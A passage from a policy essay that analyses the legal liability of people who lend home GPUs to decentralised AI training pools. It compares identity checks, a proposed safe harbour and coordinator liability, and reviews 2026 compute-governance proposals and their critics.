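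The most serious risk is possessing images of child sexual abuse. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University found more than 1,000 confirmed images of abuse through LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. Anyone who had downloaded the pictures could have had some of the abuse images without knowing it. American federal law punishes knowing possession, so an unsuspecting contributor is not guilty. But the statute covers stored data that a computer can convert into an image, so storing the images as numerical codes is no excuse. Someone who reads a credible report about the dataset and keeps downloading it faces a much greater legal risk.

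The contributor's actions after a discovery also matter. Federal law gives a defence to a person who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. Germany set a minimum sentence of one year in 2021, but lowered it in 2024 because prosecutors were having to pursue parents and teachers who had passed on images to warn others. A contributor who finds such material should disconnect the machine and call the police, and should not post a sample in the pool's chat room.

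Deleting a portion of the dataset afterwards would not cure a copyright problem, because the problem is the copying itself. *Position* warns developers that a court may order them to destroy the model, which would also end a member's share of its future income. EU law is more lenient toward a contributor who holds ordinary web pages. It allows anyone to copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access, the owner has not reserved the right, and they keep the copies no longer than the analysis needs. Covenant replaces used data, which meets the last condition, but the exception does not cover pirated books.

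The model may also be a copy of the works it was trained on. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that if a court regards a released model as a reproduction of the works it can repeat, whoever releases it is directly liable, and the defence that protected the makers of video recorders does not apply. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that a model contained copies of the song lyrics it had memorised. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that an image generator was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. Under the Munich ruling, a Covenant participant with all 72 billion parameters might have copies of other people's work on their own disk. It would be very hard to find a song on the disk of a contributor who holds only four of a model's 32 layers.

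Training text often contains personal data. *You Still See Me* (2024) observes that people whose own devices train a model may unwittingly become controllers or processors under European data protection law. A pool contributor who receives web pages about strangers faces more legal risk than these device owners, because those strangers can ask what the contributor has done with their data.

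## Customer checks, safe harbours and coordinator liability compared

Under existing law, the hobbyist who joined a well-documented run would probably win a lawsuit over the $10 million fraud, but only after paying a lawyer. The victims would still have to find a coordinator with money. Legislators' main options for a better result are requiring identity checks, protecting contributors who meet certain conditions, and making the coordinator liable for what goes wrong.

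Five questions help compare these options: who has the information, who can prevent the harm most cheaply, who can pay for it, what burden the rule places on honest participants, and how easily a dishonest one can avoid it. The second question comes from Guido Calabresi, an American law professor and judge. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should usually place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For example, if a 50-cent valve would stop a heater from leaking gas, and the tenant's only protection is to watch it all night, the manufacturer should pay for the explosion.

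For a pool, this reasoning favours holding the coordinator liable, but it does not excuse everyone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which relies on a related analysis by the economist Steven Shavell, adds that several parties may each be able to reduce a harm. A rule that completely exempts one of them gives that party too little reason to be careful. A contributor's only precaution worth much is leaving a harmful training run, and a good rule would preserve the reason to do so.

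### Three duties with one name

People who call for know-your-customer rules in training pools may mean that contributors must check the submitter (the person who wants a model trained), that coordinators must check the submitter, or that coordinators must check the contributors.

Checking who submits a training job might deter someone who wants to commission a fraud model, or help police find that person later. But the coordinators of the best-known runs submitted the work themselves. Pluralis, for example, was training its own model, so it had no submitter to check, and its contributors could have identified it from its website. A duty to check submitters matters mainly for rental marketplaces and any future pool that trains models for outside customers.

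Checking contributors could keep out people under sanctions, stop saboteurs from returning under new accounts, and help victims name defendants, but it would not reveal what the submitter plans to do with the model. Agora's Authorizer checks machines and accounts, not legal identities, so a government that wanted names would have to add an identity check.

Coordinators can guard against sabotage without knowing contributors' names. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a system in which contributors put down a deposit. Other machines occasionally repeat a contributor's calculations, and a contributor who sent false results loses the deposit. Long works for Pluralis and is one of the main advocates of decentralized training. A deposit protects privacy better than a passport scan, but it excludes people who cannot afford to tie up the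 money.

### What a check costs a home GPU

In its 2024 draft, the Commerce Department estimated that one identity check would cost $39. An RTX 4090 rented out day and night at 40 cents an hour would bring in about $290 a month. The card draws up to 450 watts, so electricity at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $55, leaving $235. One check would use up a sixth of that. Few cards are busy all the time, and an owner whose card is idle for half the month would lose a third of the profit to a single check.

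An automated service that compares a photograph of a passport with a selfie can cost far less than 20 minutes of an employee's time. At $2 a check, the owner would need to work the card for five hours to pay for one. So the price matters less than how many people must repeat the check. The 330 machines in the Pluralis run belonged to 176 operators, which gives these totals for a single training run at $39 a check:

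| Duty | Number of checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator checks the submitter | 176, all on the same person | About $6,900 |
| The coordinator checks the submitter | 1 | $39 |
| The coordinator checks each operator | 176 | About $6,900 |

If each contributor's machine was worth 40 cents an hour, the contributors' computing over the whole run was worth about $20,000. Checking all the operators would have cost a third of that. The cost of a check weighs more heavily on small contributors. Someone who supplies eight data-centre chips that together rent for $20 an hour recovers it in two hours, while the owner of one gaming card needs four days.

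The coordinator can therefore check a submitter far more easily than the contributors can. It also has a contract with the submitter and can refuse the job before any computation starts. Contributors have no reason to repeat the check as long as they can see that somebody has done it.

Identity checks cost money and also put contributors at risk. A coordinator that collects copies of passports from volunteers in many countries has to protect them from thieves, who could use them to impersonate the owners. The records would also make contributors easier to sue. BitTorrent users faced lawsuits largely because copyright owners could get their names from internet providers. Lawsuits against individuals reduced file sharing only for a while.

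Dishonest people can often avoid the checks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers identity checks technically simple for a single provider but hard to coordinate, because a customer whom one provider refuses can go to another provider or another country. Some developers may also split a large training run among providers so that each provider's share is too small to require reporting.

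Software that recognises suspicious work would not solve the problem either. Ansari reports that programs can identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Their accuracy falls when the training is spread across several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against people who try to disguise the work. Such a program would be of little use in a pool, because everyone already knows that the machines are training a model, and power consumption cannot show what the model is for.

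### A safe harbour with four conditions

The existing safe harbours fit training badly, so a legislature would have to write a new one. It could provide that a person who lends computing power to a training run owes no damages for harm the model causes, and is not guilty of any offence that people can commit unknowingly, if:

1. the coordinator had published the model's purpose and main datasets before the contributor joined;
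2. a coordinator with a public legal name and address admitted the contributor's machine;
3. the contributor stopped within 48 hours of receiving a notice of a specific wrong in the run, or of learning about it in some other way;
4. the contributor had not adapted or advertised the service for an unlawful use.

The duty to stop on notice comes from the rules for hosting companies, and the ban on tailoring comes from *Cox*. The forty-eight-hour deadline is short, but a contributor only has to close a program to meet it. Judges should still be able to order contributors to disconnect. As in American copyright law, failing to qualify for the safe harbour should not in itself make anyone liable.

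Notices should go to the coordinator, who would have to pass them to every contributor within a day. The claimant would then not need to trace contributors, who could keep their names private unless they ignored the notice. The rule would also need a penalty for false notices, because otherwise a rival could drive contributors out of a pool by alleging piracy. The coordinator could publicly dispute a notice, with the same penalty for a false answer, and contributors could then return until a court decided.

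Pluralis's contributors would have met the first two conditions, because the company named its dataset and admitted each machine. Covenant's participants would have struggled to meet the admission condition as worded, because they needed nobody's approval to join. However, the organisers published their own names, and a validator decided whose updates counted. The condition would be better if it required an identified person to run the project, so that somebody could receive a notice and act on it. Contributors to Crowd-v1 would not qualify, because its description names no training data. That would seldom matter for a small hobby model, because the ordinary rules would probably protect its contributors anyway.

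The insider would lose protection 48 hours after reading the coordinator's message about investment scams. That is probably too generous, because someone who has learned from the coordinator that the only aim is fraud needs no time to investigate. The grace period should apply only to notices from outsiders. The member would keep protection for the computing but not for the pool's debts, because the safe harbour covers lending a machine, not owning a business.

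After *Taamneh* and *Cox*, American contributors who know nothing of a wrong face little risk from aiding claims, so the harbour would mainly give them certainty and an early end to a lawsuit. It would help more in Britain, where the offence of making an abuse-image generator has no written defence of ignorance. In Germany it could remove the risk of having to pay for a warning letter. The harbour would also affect coordinators indirectly, because contributors who want protection would prefer pools whose organisers give their names and publish their data.

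### Anonymous jobs

The supplier in the fraud example was paid by the hour to train a few layers in an anonymous job. As drafted, the safe harbour excludes the supplier on two grounds: nobody published the job's purpose, and no publicly named party took responsibility for it.

The exclusion hurts customers who have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A company that trains a model on its customers' letters cannot publish the letters, and a new firm may not want competitors to know what it is building. Owners of home GPUs would either refuse such work or accept it without protection. But if the harbour covered every anonymous job, fraudsters would look for owners who never ask questions, and the law would reward those owners with protection.

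As a compromise, a rental marketplace or a pool's coordinator would verify the submitter's identity, obtain a signed description of the model and its data, and keep both records in case a court needs them. The card's owner would see only a general category, such as "text model, customer's own documents". Each submitter would need one check, and the marketplace could add its cost to the fee.

Suppose the submitter lies and trains a model for fraud. The graphics card's owner would be protected, police would have the submitter's name, and the marketplace would be liable only if it had skipped the check or ignored something obvious, such as a readable request for fake bank letters. If the submitter used a stolen passport, the victims would have nobody to sue, but they would be no worse off than they are now.

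An owner who worked on a job whose submitter nobody could identify would not qualify for the harbour. The ordinary rules would apply instead, and under those rules merely failing to ask is seldom enough for liability. The harbour would therefore give an advantage to owners who chose accountable customers, but would not by itself stop others from working for anonymous ones. To stop them, legislators would have to make it an offence to train models for unidentified customers, which would again require every owner to check the submitter, with the costs that entails.

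### How much do real coordinators control?

Coordinator liability makes sense only if coordinators control the important parts of training, and evidence from real runs indicates that they do. Pluralis chose the data and the design, admitted the machines, and ran the first and last layers itself. At one moment in May 2026, its dashboard showed it supplying 92 per cent of the pool's computing capacity. The remaining 8 per cent equalled about seven RTX 4090s, so few contributors can have been connected then, and contributors probably supplied a much larger share over the whole run. Still, Pluralis was plainly able to train without them.

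Covenant's organisers also made changes during training. *Covenant-72B* reports that when the model stopped improving late in the run, they reduced how far each round's combined update could move it. For the last stage, they chose a richer mixture of text. A coordinator who can make such changes can also remove pirated books from the data or stop a run whose purpose has changed.

Coordinators lose most of their control over a model when they publish its weights, because they cannot supervise everyone who downloads it. Strict liability for every later crime would make a coordinator liable for crimes by others, however careful it had been. It would be fairer to hold coordinators responsible for their earlier decisions about which data to use, which tests to run, which safeguards to add, and whether to publish at all. A coordinator who found that the model readily wrote convincing scam messages,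 and published it anyway without safeguards, would have to explain that choice. A coordinator who had taken reasonable care would not be liable. Gabriel Weil's objection to negligence applies here, because for the most dangerous models even reasonable care may leave a serious risk. No pool has yet trained a model nearly that dangerous.

Liability could discourage small coordinators more than large ones, because a company with a legal department can document its tests, while a student who organises a run for fun may give up. Legislators could require tests only for larger models, such as those above the European Commission's 10²³ mark, which would include Covenant-72B but not INTELLECT-1 or Pluralis-8B. This would exempt small models meant for a crime, but criminal law already covers people who knowingly make them.

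### Coordinators without money, and pools without coordinators

A coordinator may be at fault but unable to pay. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best-known startups in the field had raised about $145 million between them. Nous Research had raised $50 million, Prime Intellect $20 million and Pluralis $7.6 million. Pluralis's funding would not have covered the $10 million fraud, even if it had spent none of it.

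Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for drivers. An insurer would have its own reason to ask what data the coordinator used and how it tested the model, and might check more effectively than an official who visits once a year. But insurers set prices from past claims, and training pools have none, so early policies might be expensive or exclude the most serious harms. A cheaper alternative is for the pool to hold back part of its income, or of contributors' tokens, in a compensation fund. Contributors would then pay a small, known amount instead of facing unknown, unlimited liability.

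Identifying the coordinator can be harder than recovering damages from it. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes training runs coordinated by smart contracts on the Solana blockchain "with no human intermediary". The same announcement lists the datasets the company was mixing for a run, so people were still choosing what the model would learn. In such cases, a court should look past the software to the people who chose the data, funded the run or released the model. The European Data Protection Board similarly refused to treat decentralisation as an exemption for blockchains.

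Kryś and colleagues describe a harder case in which machines coordinate one another directly and no one is clearly accountable. Long calls the inability to halt such a system the "No-Off Problem" and regards it as the main risk of the method he advocates. A company can switch off its own servers, but a model that runs across a network of volunteers keeps working as long as enough of them stay. If the model earns money, they have a reason to stay and others have a reason to join.

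Long mentions an emergency remedy in which outsiders join the run and send bad updates until the model is useless. This works only if the pool checks contributions poorly, and good pools are improving their checks. Covenant scaled every update against the typical size so that no participant could dominate a round. A government would also need legal authority to sabotage a run, because sabotaging strangers' computers is normally a crime.

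If a pool really has no coordinator, nobody can meet the safe harbour's second condition, so its contributors would have no special protection. Making them jointly liable for the whole loss would discourage people from joining and give victims somebody to sue, but the person sued would be whoever was easiest to trace, who might have run a gaming card for six days and could not have tested the model. Contributors who knew about the wrong would already be liable under the ordinary rules, as might those who voted on the pool's decisions. For the rest, a small fixed penalty for joining a large run without an identified coordinator would be fairer than joint liability, and it would still give people a reason to check for a coordinator before joining.

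### The options side by side

| Question | Customer checks | Safe harbour for contributors | Coordinator liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the information? | The submitter knows the purpose; a check mainly establishes the name | The coordinator, who must publish it | The coordinator already has most of it |
| Who can prevent harm most cheaply? | The coordinator, by checking each submitter once | Contributors can only leave, and the harbour gives them a reason to | The coordinator, through data, tests and the decision to release |
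| Who can pay? | The submitter, if police find a real one | Nobody new; protected contributors drop out | The coordinator, if it has insurance |
| Cost to honest participants | Up to $39 a check, and the loss of privacy | Small for contributors; coordinators must publish data | Testing and insurance, which weigh most on small projects |
| Ease of avoidance | High: use another provider, another country or a false name | Low: people who avoid it only lose protection | Moderate: hide, move abroad or hold no assets |

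Coordinator liability does best on information and prevention, which matter most if the aim is fewer harmful models, but it is weak on payment. Safe harbours prevent little harm by themselves, but this one would make it harder for an anonymous coordinator to recruit machines, and so would support coordinator liability where it is easiest to avoid. Of the three identity checks, only the coordinator's check on outside submitters seems worth requiring. Checking contributors costs as much as the safe harbour is likely to save them, and it identifies the people least able to prevent the harm.

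This ranking depends on the kind of harm. Courts can deal with a $10 million fraud after it happens. No coordinator or insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and the threat of a lawsuit would be a poor safeguard. People who expect AI to become that dangerous want governments to act before training starts.

### Oversight, and the people who fear losing it

Researchers on compute governance, which means regulating AI through computing power, point out that computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because large data centres are easy to find, governments can restrict who buys chips, and anyone can count operations. Toth and Oprisa present decentralised training as a direct challenge to this approach, since it would let smaller groups train capable models without a data centre.

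Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines whether governments could halt AI later, not whether they should do so now. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. He lists distributed training among the developments that might make a later halt impossible. A frontier model may need 10,000 or more GPUs to train but only a few to run, and once it exists nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. He concludes that governments need to be able to stop the training.

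Barnett suggests several responses to training across many small sites. Governments could limit the memory of an unmonitored group of chips, or lower the number of chips people may keep without monitoring. Internet providers could look for traffic patterns that suggest training, and intelligence agencies could search for hidden runs. He acknowledges that lower limits make monitoring more intrusive and that skilled opponents might disguise the traffic. All these measures would affect people who use their graphics cards for other things. He also notes that a system based mainly on legal liability would need less comprehensive monitoring.

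How urgent this is depends on how far behind pools are. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge across many subjects. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in July 2023, more than two and a half years before the Covenant report, scored 65.6 per cent. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, published in October 2026 for the Decentralization Research Center, an organisation sympathetic to such projects, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen drew on 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives. They found that training at the frontier remained concentrated in a few companies. The investor Brukhman (2026) claims in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that decentralised networks are catching up faster than either the United States or China. The results so far show progress, but they do not show that these networks are catching up that quickly.

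Decentralised training could still produce dangerous models even if it stays behind the leading companies. MIRI's researchers assume that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, in three years a run the size of Covenant-72B would produce a model as capable as one that now takes about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Kryś and colleagues recommend asking how much risk a pool's model adds to that of models already available. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind and defences improve.

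### The sceptics

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies internet governance, thinks AI governance rests on a mistake. According to The Living Library's summary of his argument, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he regards what people call AI as a general function of distributed computing that has existed in primitive form since the 1950s. If that is right, nobody can govern AI without governing computers, networks, data and software in general. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller objects that current proposals are often impractical or require "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could turn against their supporters.

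Training pools illustrate his point. The same graphics card plays games, edits film and trains a model, so a government that wanted to control home training would have to watch home computers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues support strict limits, but in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* they doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable".

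The hardware will not soon do the monitoring by itself either. Ansari judges that chips that count their own operations still need research. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years before enough of them were in use. Older cards in people's homes would still lack the feature.

Mueller's objection is strong against checks on contributors and against any licence for owning a GPU. It is much weaker against coordinator liability, which applies to a person who selects data, recruits machines and publishes a model. A court can judge those decisions without defining AI or searching people's homes. Governments can also regulate a general technology at particular points. Cars can be used in crimes, for example, and governments register them and license drivers without controlling everything people do on roads.

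### The case for pools

Advocates of decentralised training think regulators are focusing on the wrong danger. Long expects the cost of training to leave a few companies and governments in control of the best models. In his example, a pupil who asks an AI tutor whether oligopolies are bad will get the same answer as millions of others, shaped by a handful of firms using secret data. In the pools he proposes, contributors would own a share of the model in proportion to their work, the data and methods would be public, and small countries could take part without building a data centre.

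Kryś and colleagues accept that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people from concentrated power. They also note that most of the world's data is private, such as conversations and records from cars, and that its owners do not want to hand it to an AI company. Some methods would let these owners train a shared model without the data leaving their machines. This is a legitimate reason to want a pool in which the coordinator cannot see everything, and a rule that treated secrecy as proof of guilt would prevent such pools.

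Long concludes that openness and shared control make pools safer overall than private laboratories. His argument about openness supports the safe harbour's first condition, because a pool that already publishes its purpose and data loses nothing by being required to. His argument about shared control is weaker. In his design nobody can extract the complete model, so people cannot remove its safeguards at home. But this protection depends on contributors voting responsibly, and they earn money from the model's popularity.

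He also compares the power drawn by Meta's AI chips and by Bitcoin mining. Meta planned to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would draw about 0.24 gigawatts at full power. The computers that mined Bitcoin in 2022 drew about 17 gigawatts, because the network paid their owners. Paying contributors may therefore attract far more hardware than relying on volunteers has. But training needs far more communication between machines than Bitcoin mining does, so a training pool could not grow as easily.

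### Proposals of 2026 and their effect on pools

Several proposals for controlling the most advanced AI would not cover today's pools. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the AI company Anthropic wants binding rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and are also large in some other respect, such as having over $500 million in AI revenue. No pool has reached that FLOP threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for compulsory risk assessments, testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a commercial interest in that view.

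A US bill from March 2026 would stop the construction of large data centres. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* gives the threshold as 20 megawatts, along with conditions on cooling or on the power each rack receives. About 44,000 RTX 4090s would draw that much, and they would have to be in one place to count. The bill would therefore not affect computing pools, and it might drive developers towards them by making data centres scarcer.

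The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, defines developers more broadly, as people who "design, code, produce, own, or substantially modify" an advanced system, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Contributors who receive a share of the model could count as owners, though only for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill also calls for proposals on continuously monitoring hardware, and these might eventually affect people who rent out their cards.

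In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, whose published outline has no such size limit. The bill would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written its rules. An individual who tried to break or get round either the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

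A contributor would need to know from that text whether lending a GPU counts as developing a model and whether the crime requires knowledge. A hobbyist cannot tell in advance whether a run will produce a system that matches human abilities or could easily be modified to do so. Because the maximum sentence is 20 years, the bill should state that a contributor is guilty only if they knew what the run was for, and not leave the point to a judge.

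Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, propose the most far-reaching limits, in an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B would all have needed approval, and Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored building. An RTX 4090 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, so home users would be far below this threshold. But a Covenant participant with eight B200s would be just above it, because a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100. The agreement would also restrict research that undermines verification, and Barnett lists advances in distributed training among the subjects to restrict. Writing the software for a pool could therefore become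 illegal.

Critics doubt that such an agreement can work. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons often behind these plans, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for an agreement.

If governments adopted a licensing system, they could apply it to pools without monitoring home computers. The coordinator would apply for approval, since it plans the run and can estimate its size, and the regulator would publish a list of approved runs. Contributors would only have to look up a run before joining. The list could also replace the safe harbour's first two conditions. Anyone who kept lending a GPU to a large run after being warned that it was not on the list would struggle to plead ignorance.
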